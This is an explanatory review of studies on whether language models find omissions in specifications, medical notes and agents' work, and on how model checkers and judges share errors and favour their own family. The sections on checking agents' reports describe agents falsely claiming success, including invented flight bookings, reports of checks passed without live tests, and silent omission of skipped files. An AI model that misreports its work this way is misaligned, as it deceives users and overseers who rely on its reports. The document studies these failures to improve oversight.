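Of the 164 test suites that the 14B model wrote in one study, 115 ran normally but rejected a program known to be correct, because they expected the wrong result. Another 15 crashed. Chen and colleagues therefore run each suite on a known correct program and discard those that reject it.

Suppose a model writes a test suite for the clinic's cancellation rule, and one test requires the system to refuse a cancellation exactly 24 hours before the appointment. The rule allows cancellations up to 24 hours before, so a correct program accepts this one and fails the test. The filter then discards the suite.

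Without the filter, the suites wrongly rejected between 58% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 95% (Mistral 7B) of correct programs. The suites that passed the filter rejected about 5% at most. But only 39% of the suites by Qwen2.5-72B passed, along with 27% of those by the 14B model and 5% of those by Mistral, so a team relying on the filter would have no usable tests for most of its features.

Chen and colleagues recovered many of the discarded test suites by running the correct program and replacing each wrong expected result with the program's output. For the 14B model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of the incorrect programs. Mistral's share rose more than tenfold. The models had apparently chosen good inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs.

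Both methods look slightly worse on unfamiliar code. The original correct programs came from two Qwen models. When the researchers switched to programs by three other model families, the 14B model's filtered suites wrongly rejected 6% of them instead of 1%. For repaired suites, the rate rose to between 8% and 16%, depending on which model had written them. The larger obstacle, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that both methods need a correct program, and writing that program may be the entire task.

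The filter also removes only suites that test for invented requirements. A suite that doesn't test cancellation still accepts the correct program, so it passes. About a quarter of the Mistral suites that passed accepted every program they were run on. Finding missing requirements would take the opposite test, in which the checker has to reject a program known to lack something.

### Checking notes against a conversation

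A study of medical notes comes closer to requirements work. AI products now listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 500 notes, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in 202. They measured the fraction of cases in which a judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact version. Guessing would give 0.5.

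Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When a judge was given only one note, as it would be in practice, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the prompt and taking a vote among several answers did not fix this.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one, which replaced one open question with many closed ones. A program that ran these steps separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the single prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. The benchmark may also favour this approach, because Fox and colleagues built the answer key from lists of facts that models had extracted.

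People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. An experienced doctor expects a note to cover allergies and notices when it doesn't, in effect checking the note against a mental list.

### Two different questions about a specification

A model can answer a closed question such as "Does any line let a parent book for a child?" by reading five lines and judging whether any of them does. An open question such as "What is missing from this specification?" requires the model to write out the clinic's requirements and then find the ones that the document lacks. The GDPR tool described earlier uses only closed questions, one for each of its 23 criteria. ReqCompleter's table of things to create, read, update and delete also turns the open question into closed ones.

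A list makes checking easier, but someone has to write it, and the check will miss anything the list leaves out. When a model writes the list from its general knowledge, it still has to think of the absent items, just at an earlier stage. Listing the facts helped with the medical notes because the transcripts contained them all.

The difference also affects projects in which one model drafts requirements and another criticizes them. If the critic only deletes wrong items, precision rises but recall stays the same, however many rounds the models go through, because missing requirements such as the parent's booking are never added.

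Programs that build software from requirements seem to have a related weakness. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, recognized a task as impossible far more often when its instructions contradicted each other than when information was missing. They often invented the missing information and carried on.

### How much do these tests resemble real specifications?

Deleted lines resemble a real gap only when a fuller document exists, such as an earlier version of the specification. If the remaining wording hasn't changed, ordinary comparison software is the better tool. Fu and colleagues note that their setup may overestimate how well models do without the original, and that solving the benchmark would not show that a model handles omissions well.

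The word lists are even less like real specifications, which have no fixed set of candidates and no mechanical rule for what belongs. The synonym lists are vague in the same way as a specification, because no final list exists and a sensible addition can count as an error. K C and colleagues encountered this problem with GPT-4o and found most of its supposed false alarms reasonable.

The medical notes are the best match, since checking a note against a consultation is much like checking a specification against an interview. But deleting a line from a note doesn't always remove the fact it records. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in the intact notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. Specifications also repeat information, so a deleted requirement's content may remain elsewhere, and a detector that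 raises no flag could be right.

In all of these tests, as with seeded omissions in general, the missing item was in a source available to the experimenters and usually to the model. None of the scores measures how often a model would supply a line that is in no document or transcript, such as the one about parents.

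## Can a model find what was left out of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as opening and editing files and running commands, until it decides that the job is done. Suppose the clinic fills in the blank in line 3 and gives its five requirements to an agent. The agent builds booking, cancelling, reminders and the doctors' daily list, but leaves out the fee for missed appointments and reports that all five requirements are finished. It also builds no way for a parent to book for a child, because nobody wrote that requirement down.

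Three things have gone wrong, and each shows up in a different comparison:

| Check | What the checker compares | What it would find at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Work check | the finished work with the written requirements | no code charges the fee |
| Request check | the written requirements with what the user needs | no line mentions parents |
| Report check | the agent's report with the record of its actions | the agent claimed five requirements and built four |

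The request check is ordinary requirements checking, except that the checker also has the code and the project's files, which may contain clues. The work check is closer to what the GDPR tool does, because the five lines supply closed questions such as "Does the system charge a fee after a missed appointment?" The report check is the least like requirements checking, because the checker can test the agent's claim that everything is finished, unless the agent leaves the unfinished part out of its report.

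The clinic learns little about the other checks when the work passes one. If the agent adds the fee, its work matches the request and its report is true, but parents still can't book.

### Checking work against a written list

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a successful check of an agent's work. The agent had to edit a large text file using a script of three short macros, which are stored sequences of keystrokes. The checker read the record of the agent's actions, then opened the finished files itself. It listed each requirement with a yes or no and the evidence for it, and correctly rated the work 100% complete. At the clinic, the same form would have a row for the fee marked "no".

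Checkers are not always this reliable. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checkers, which used the same checklist for each task, with human verdicts on 120 runs by agents that operate computer programs. A hard-coded program that read the application's exact state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while a language model matched it on 95. The two were closer on single checklist items, at 97.3% and 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole run. These agreement rates also don't distinguish between passing unfinished work and failing finished work.

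*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains why a checker that gets only an agent's own account and the last web page often can't tell whether the work was done. The final answer looks the same whether the agent read a price on the right page or made it up. Supplying every page would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task on content-heavy pages, which could cost more than the task itself.

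*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker that saw only a customer's goal and the support agent's final reply. Its false-alarm rate was 33%, although its prompt included a warning that being unable to verify something is not evidence of a fault. The study also treats stopping too early as a separate fault from calling the wrong tool, inventing an input or making an unsupported claim. Without that separation, a good overall score could hide a weakness at finding omissions.

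*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) also uses separate labels for steps to remove and steps that are missing, in plans for household tasks. Its checkers consistently caught unfinished plans, such as one in which the bread was sliced but the sandwich was never assembled, but they missed some redundant steps. This is the reverse of the pattern in the word-list and medical-note tests. A likely reason is that the goal mentions the sandwich, so the checker only has to look for one in the plan.

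### Three tests in AgentMonBench

The most detailed test so far is AgentMonBench, from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It measures how well a checker finds decisions that a user ought to confirm, and has three parts with 100 examples each.

**SpecGAP** removes conditions from a task document. The documents come from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, who took existing software projects and had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents describe each one in enough detail for another agent to rebuild it. Sun and colleagues then did the following:

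1. They chose four or five conditions per document, where possible, whose absence would leave a programmer with a real choice. One was the rule for scoring unanswered questions in an evaluation, which can reverse the ranking of the models being evaluated.
2. They deleted every passage that stated these conditions, and checked that the rest neither gave them away nor stopped making sense.
3. They located the code that carries out each deleted condition.

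This produced 484 deleted conditions. The checker receives the shortened document and the unchanged code, and must list what the code does that the document doesn't require. For example, if someone deleted the 24-hour limit from line 2 of the clinic's specification, the checker should report the software's refusal of late cancellations as something to confirm with the clinic.

SpecGAP is therefore a request check in which the answer is always in the code. It measures whether a checker can spot a choice that a programmer made without instructions, but not whether the checker would think of the parents, because neither the document nor the code deals with them.

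Two people separately reviewed the answer key and agreed on 447 of the 484 conditions, or 92.4%. They judged whether the key correctly describes each deleted condition and its code, so their agreement doesn't show whether the documents have other gaps. The documents probably do, since Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out internal details to give programmers some freedom. Sun and colleagues ask only for omissions that matter to users, which should exclude most of these details, but a checker that reports a real gap outside the key still loses precision.

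**SilentSwap** changes the code but not the document. An AI tool made five small changes to each of 100 projects, and each change alters one behaviour that the document describes. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. At the clinic, a change might make the system refuse a cancellation exactly 24 hours before the appointment. If the existing tests try only cancellations 30 and 10 hours ahead, they still pass.

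Sun and colleagues verified every change by running the software. The project's own tests had to pass before and after the change, and a new test written for that change had to pass before it and fail after it. They also ran each new test with the other four changes in place, to make sure none of them caused the failure. Reviewers agreed on 468 of the 500 changes.

This is a work check, but the planted faults are wrong behaviours, whereas the clinic's forgotten fee would be a missing one. The prompt also gives the exact number of changes, five, which a reviewer of real work would not know.

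To build **FeedbackTrace**, Sun and colleagues drew on *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents on their own projects. They selected 100 sessions in which the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and cut each record off just before the objection. The checker reads what remains and names the one decision that the user most needs to confirm. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

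The answer key here reflects what a user cared about, so it avoids the main weakness of seeded omissions. But it includes only problems the user noticed. The clinic's missing parents would enter the key only if somebody at the clinic mentioned them after seeing the agent's work. Sun and colleagues also kept only sessions with exactly one qualifying decision, and they tell the checker in the prompt that there is one.

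None of the eight models checked its own work. SpecGAP and SilentSwap used software from existing projects, and FeedbackTrace used work by other agents, though some of those agents may belong to the same model family as a checker.

### How the checkers scored

For SpecGAP, two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, grade the answers. Each grader pairs the checker's findings one to one with the deleted conditions. A pair earns 1 point if the finding covers the main behaviour and 0.5 if it covers part of it. The score is F1, as in the word-list tests, but with total points in place of the number of correct items.

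Suppose a document lacks five conditions and a checker reports six findings. Two match fully, one matches partly and three match nothing. Counting the partial match as half gives a total of 2.5 and an F1 of 5/11, or 0.45, which is about what GPT-5.6 Sol scored on average.

The SilentSwap score in the table below is 1 for a project if the checker explains all five changes correctly, 0.5 if it explains four, and 0 otherwise. The FeedbackTrace score is 1 if the checker identifies the same decision, consequence and question for the user as the answer key, and 0.5 if it gets only part of this. Each cell gives the score with ordinary access to the files or the session record, then the score with a graph that organizes the same evidence.

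| Checker | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |

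Even the best checkers did badly on SpecGAP, where the difficult part was noticing that a condition was missing. When GPT-5.6 Sol did find a deleted condition, it usually asked the user a good question about it, averaging 0.92 on the graders' score for whether the question would settle the matter.

Kimi K3 scored 0.690 on SilentSwap, which means it explained at least four of the five changes in more than two thirds of the projects. This fits the pattern that models find wrong items more easily than missing ones, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

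The ranking of the models is less informative because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ran with a low level of reasoning and the other six ran with none. Reasoning nearly closed the gap between judging and writing on the word lists that Chen and colleagues used, so it may explain part of the two models' lead here. All eight models might do better with more reasoning.

### Organizing the evidence into a graph

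A project's code can run to thousands of lines, and the behaviour that matters may depend on several files. Sun and colleagues' Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph is a program that sorts this material before the checker reads it. It makes no calls to a language model. For code, it works in four steps:

1. It splits the code into small pieces, such as single statements, and records where each came from.
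2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each consisting of a condition, an operation and a result. For the clinic, the condition might be that less than 24 hours remain, the operation a comparison of two times, and the result a refusal.
3. It groups behaviours by the function they belong to, and links functions that call each other or pass data to each other.
4. It ranks the files by how well they match the task document. The checker chooses files from this list and receives the matching functions, their direct neighbours in the graph, and the related passages of the document.

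For an agent's session record, the program groups each user demand with the actions and replies that followed it.

The graph raised the average SpecGAP score of the eight models from about 0.35 to 0.40. The average score for pointing to the right code rose more, from 0.39 to 0.48. Seven of the eight models improved on SpecGAP, although Claude Sonnet 5 barely did. A simpler graph that showed only which functions call or contain which others lowered the SpecGAP score of seven models.

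When Sun and colleagues removed the links and the grouping by function from the graph, all three models they tested did worse than with no graph. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.250 with ordinary access, 0.326 with the full graph and about 0.125 with an unconnected list of behaviours. The gain from the full graph therefore seems to depend on keeping related behaviours together, since cutting code into short descriptions can make checking harder.

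The graph also cannot do much about the most common failure, which is missing an omission when the relevant code is available. By GLM-5.2's grading, Kimi K3 failed on 258 of the 484 deleted conditions even with the graph, and in 196 of those cases it had the relevant code in front of it. The proportions were similar for GLM-5.3 and Luna. To succeed, the checker has to read the code, see that it makes a choice, and realize that the document never mentions that choice. Better retrieval only helps with reading the code.

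### False alarms on complete work

The examples behind the main scores all contain something to find, so Sun and colleagues separately tested three of the models on 50 examples that contained something worth raising and 50 that did not. The models only had to say whether there was anything the user needed to know.

| Checker | Access | SpecGAP: gaps flagged | SpecGAP: false alarms | FeedbackTrace: problems flagged | FeedbackTrace: false alarms |
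|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ordinary | 64% | 28% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | graph | 76% | 22% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | ordinary | 76% | 22% | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | graph | 84% | 20% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | ordinary | 70% | 24% | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | graph | 80% | 16% | 54% | 16% |

On real sessions, Luna flagged nearly everything, so its flags carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 with the graph did best, but its error rates would still be a burden in use. About 83% of its flags on SpecGAP were right, but that figure depends on half of the examples having gaps. If one document in ten had a gap, the same error rates would mean that only about 36% of its flags were right.

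These three models did worse on longer records. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% of the longest third. Using the graph recovered about 11 points of the difference. This matters because users are most likely to need a checker after long sessions that they did not follow themselves.

### Can an agent work out what the user left unsaid?

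A checker might not have to find the missing requirement if the agent finds it first. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They call the ability outcome alignment: delivering what the task requires even though the user has stated only part of it.

They began with 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. They considered any evidence available before the user stated the requirement, including errors from earlier in the session, so an agent could not have inferred all of that 52% at the start.

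TiGanEval has 64 tasks with five requirements each. In the paper's running example, a shop's payments keep timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The owner doesn't know that most of these payments went through and only the reply was lost. A simple retry would charge customers twice, but an agent can avoid this by reading the request logs, which show what happened.

There is evidence of every unstated requirement in the code, the records or the results of an experiment the agent can run. The user's instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. After each delivery, a model playing the user reports one visible consequence of an unmet requirement, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again. It can deliver up to four times in total.

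The table gives the average share of the five requirements that an agent met. "Literal" agents were prompted to do only what the user asked, while "inferring" agents were prompted to treat the request as evidence.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Inferring, first delivery | Inferring, fourth delivery | Full instructions, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 61.9% | 88.8% |
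| Kimi K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 93.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's first delivery met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks when it had full instructions, compared with 10.9% when it had to infer requirements. The best result without full instructions was 28.1%, from MiMo-v2.6-Pro.

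Literal agents built on the eight strongest models met between 1.3 and 2.5 of the five requirements, although an average instruction covers about 0.7. Either careful programming satisfies some requirements by accident or the prompt did not stop the agents from inferring. In both cases, the 49% to 69% in the second column overstates how much the agents inferred because they were told to. The inferring prompt added 0.8 to 1.7 requirements.

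On its first delivery, GPT-5.6 Sol met 64% of the requirements on software tasks and 23% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that an unmet software requirement usually makes something fail when the agent runs the code, while an unmet research requirement, such as a missing control, produces no error, so the agent has to notice it by reading.

The user's reports helped mostly with the problem the user had just described. After the first delivery, the eight strongest models fixed 37% to 59% of the reported requirements by the next delivery, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone reported them. In one task, the user complains that a connection stayed open after a response ended. The underlying rule also covers responses that fail or that the program abandons halfway, so an agent can fix the reported problem and still break the rule.

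Giving the agent a separate planning phase did not raise the share of complete successes for any of the three models tested, and lowered the average share of requirements met for two of them. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

An audit of 100 failed attempts found that the evidence was often available. In 25 cases, the agent invented a rule and kept to it although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent's test run displayed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Another 24 attempts broke down altogether, mostly with small models. SpecGAP's checkers also usually had the relevant code in view when they missed a condition.

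TiGanEval tests agents that build things, so a separate reviewer might do better or worse. It also excludes needs that leave no trace in the project. For example, an agent could infer that parents need to book for their children if the clinic's old appointment book lists four-year-old patients, but not if the clinic has only just decided to treat children.

### Checking the report against the record

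A record of an agent's actions makes it possible to check the agent's report. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model compared agents' claims with their tool calls and could generally identify false reports of success. One came from an agent that had to email the staff handbook to a new employee. The study also describes an agent that claimed to see a flight reservation page it had never captured, then put two flights in the user's calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete.

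A report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates agents that falsely claim to have read every file from those that don't mention the files they skipped.

Sun and colleagues tried their graph on this kind of problem by building it into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The added program prompts the agent to review its plan before starting and its results before reporting. In one of five cases, Codex had to confirm that a connection to an outside service worked. Without the review, it reported that the check had passed. With the review, it found that the test had reused a stored response instead of making a live request, and told the user that the connection remained unverified.

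The review exposed a problem in all five cases, but Sun and colleagues ran each case only once with it and once without. The cases also came from known failures of the kinds the review looks for. The researchers write that Codex alone never disclosed the key issue, which is a little too harsh. In the case where the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more, Codex alone chose accuracy and explained this in its final report. With the review, Codex asked the user before choosing.

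## Do models overlook the same omissions as the models they check?

None of the models in AgentMonBench checked its own work, but a team building the clinic's booking system could easily have one model write the specification and a fresh copy of the same model look for gaps, or use two models from one company. If the first model leaves parents out of the specification, the copy may not detect the omission.

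Discussions of this risk often confuse self-preference with correlated error. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output, or its family's, higher than other judges do. Correlated error is the tendency of two models to make the same mistakes. If a copy of the model that wrote the clinic's draft rates it 6 out of 7, and a model from another company rates it 5, the extra point may be self-preference. But if neither model reports that the draft leaves out parents, both have missed the omission, whatever scores they gave. If the clinic knew how much self-preference had raised the score, it could correct for that, but the draft would still have no line about parents.

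### What overlapping misses cost

Let *a* be the share of necessary items that the author leaves out, *b* the share that the checker would fail to notice if they were missing, and *c* the correlation between the two kinds of miss. The correlation is 0 if the author's omissions give no clue to what the checker will overlook, and it rises towards 1 as the two overlook the same items. The share that both miss is

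*ab* + *c*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

The first term is the share of items both models would miss if their errors were independent, and the second adds the overlap due to correlation. If each model misses half of the items, *ab* and the square root are both 0.25. After the check, 25% of the items are still missing if the errors are independent, and 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 35%, if their correlation is 0.4. For every 100 necessary items, the author omits 50, and the checker catches 25 of them if the errors are independent and 15 if they are correlated.

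The damage also depends on how careful the author is. In this table, the checker on its own would miss half of the 100 items:

| Correlation | Still missing if the author omits 50 | Still missing if the author omits 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.33 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 35 | impossible |

At a correlation of 0.2, the checker catches 20 of the careless author's 50 omissions, but only 2 of the careful author's 10. At 0.33, the highest correlation possible in the careful author's case, it catches none of the 10. A modest correlation can therefore make a check almost useless on nearly complete work.

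Correlated misses also make a specification look more complete than it is. A team can estimate the total number of gaps from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose a specification has 100 gaps and two reviewers find 50 each. If their errors are independent, about 25 gaps will be on both lists, and the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 35 will be on both lists, and the estimate falls to 71. The two lists together contain 65 gaps, so the team would conclude that about 6 remain, when there are 35.

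### Hard items produce a correlation by themselves

Two models' errors can be correlated without a shared flaw, because some items are harder than others. Suppose that each model misses 20% of 50 easy items and 80% of 50 hard ones, and that their errors are independent within each group. Each model then misses 50 of the 100 items. Both miss 2 of the easy items and 32 of the hard ones, or 34 in total, which gives a correlation of 0.36.

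Two people would also overlook the same omissions if they found the same items hard. The clinic is left with the same number of gaps whatever the cause, but the cause matters when it decides whether to switch checkers, because switching helps only if the new checker finds different items hard.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

The closest evidence on requirements comes from the car-factory study by Perez-Acuna and colleagues, described earlier. Their best configuration found 43% of the valid security requirements in an average run, and two runs of it shared 65% to 79% of the valid requirements that either had found. If each run finds 43%, an overlap of 65% means that both miss 48% of the requirements, compared with 32% for independent runs. The implied correlation between runs is about 0.6 at 65% overlap and about 0.8 at 79%. A second run would therefore add only 5 to 9 percentage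 points to the first run's 43%, while an independent one would add about 25.

This estimate is rough because the overlap figures cover several configurations and the 43% only one, and because the models were writing lists, not checking existing ones. Runs of different models overlapped less than runs of the same model, which favours using a second model over a second run of the first.

Two papers from 2025, both summarized by Rao and Callison-Burch in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), measured errors much more broadly. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel, Struber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes grow more alike as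 the models become more capable. If that holds for omissions, a team that upgrades both its author and checker models will get fewer misses from each, but a larger share of the remaining misses will overlap.

In autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their own experiment to test whether decision models make different mistakes from generative models. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three generative models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 items, each pairing a piece of text with one criterion. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already rated.

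The researchers then took Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers, 12 from each of the seven sets with graded scales, and counted how often the generative models gave the same wrong answer. The baseline was how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating.

| Decision model | Verdicts repeating its most confident errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
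| Jev | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

The companies' more expensive models repeated almost as many errors, 94.8% of Jev's and 79.8% of the Decider's. The one exception was essays by people learning English, on which the generative models repeated the Decider's errors no more often than the baseline.

The 96% applies only to the most confident errors, where overlap was greatest. Across all of Jev's errors, the generative models exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the essays. In the worked example above, a correlation of 0.4 raised the checker's miss rate on the author's omissions by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. Although the two measures are not identical, the overlap on those six sets is about as large as in the example or larger, while on the essays it is less than half as large.

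Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The models may also share training data. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the three generative models, to label some of the training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch list these and other explanations but cannot tell them apart.

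On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three generative models gave lower ratings than people did. They were too strict, whereas a checker that overlooks a missing requirement is too lenient. The experiment shows that a model with a new design can still make the same mistakes as the others, but it doesn't measure how often models overlook the same omissions.

### Four judges with the errors of one

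A second source of evidence, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), tested whether model judges rank customer-service agents correctly. It ran 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers, on simulated airline and retail tasks. A program checked whether each agent had done what the customer needed, mostly by looking at the final state of the database. The judges read the conversations and scored them from 1 to 7.

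Across the whole range of agents, the judges' ranking was close to the program's. But in 87 pairs of agents with nearly equal success rates, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the less successful agent 27 times (31%). The average of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also got 27 pairs wrong, because the judges' errors didn't differ enough to cancel out.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the judges reverse the same pairs, but a separate count in their appendix shows looser overlap. They compared five signals: three judges, a pooled score and a model that rated only how satisfied the customer would be. On average, two signals both got wrong 40% of the pairs that at least one of them got wrong. With error rates of about a third, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between their errors. All five failed together on four pairs, where independent errors would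 produce fewer than one. Part of the overlap may come from the answer key, since success rates this close are hard to tell apart, and a wrong entry in the key makes every correct judge look wrong.

The same study also tested something closer to an omission, an agent that the researchers cut off after six steps so that it finished none of its tasks. Human raters gave its conversations an average of 4.64 out of 7, the highest of the four deliberately weakened agents, and a model that saw only the conversations gave them 4.87. A judge that also saw the goal and the agent's actions gave them 2.70. Because people overlooked the unfinished work too, the model probably didn't miss it because it belonged to the same model family as the agent. The conversations were pleasant to read, and the evidence of the unfinished work was outside them. Checkers that lack the same evidence can overlook the same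 omission even if they have nothing else in common.

### Do judges favour their own family?

In most recent studies they do, by amounts that depend heavily on the judge and on the measure.

Bodhwani and colleagues compared the scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave the same agents. Opus gave higher scores overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude models than for the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges, it was 0.67 points larger. The 0.75 points cannot be attributed to Opus alone, because GPT-5.5 may have marked Claude agents down or OpenAI agents up, and either would increase this figure.

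The bonus hardly affected the rankings. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and both put OpenAI's three agents in the top three places. By actual success, those agents ranked third, seventh and ninth, and the two best were Claude agents. Opus therefore overrated a competitor's agents in the same way as the competitor's own judge, a correlated error that did not come from self-preference.

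### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a result. Judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is the obvious way to measure bias, but the result closely followed the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers. The Yi judge appeared unbiased, giving its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%, but Yi wrote the weakest answers.

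Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers scored 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's scored 49.7% and 42.1%, also a 7.6-point difference. The Yi judge was as biased toward its own family as the Qwen judge, but Yi's weak answers hid this. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

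Familiar wording may explain much of this family effect. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, although the researchers stress that this is an association, not proof of causation. These are older models, and the order of the answers mattered more than family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

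### Current models, and an exception that did not last

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to newer models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

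| Judge | Places higher for its own answer | Points added to its own score (out of 5) | Average place of its answers, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 4.39 |
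| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 6.99 |

The published win rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers nearly one place higher than the other judges did, which was about the most it could, because the others already ranked those answers second on average.

The two measures can also give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Apparently it marked harshly in general, but marked its own answers less harshly. A team that looked only at the scores would conclude that Terra was biased against its own work.

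The bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, by about 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to style or content. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unknown whether a judge or its seven critics were more medically accurate.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four models judge how well seven agents handled customer complaints. They put the judges' scores on a common scale and measured how far each judge's score for a model exceeded the average of the other three judges' scores. Every judge favoured its own model most. The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did not favour related models, and scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 lower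 than the other judges did.

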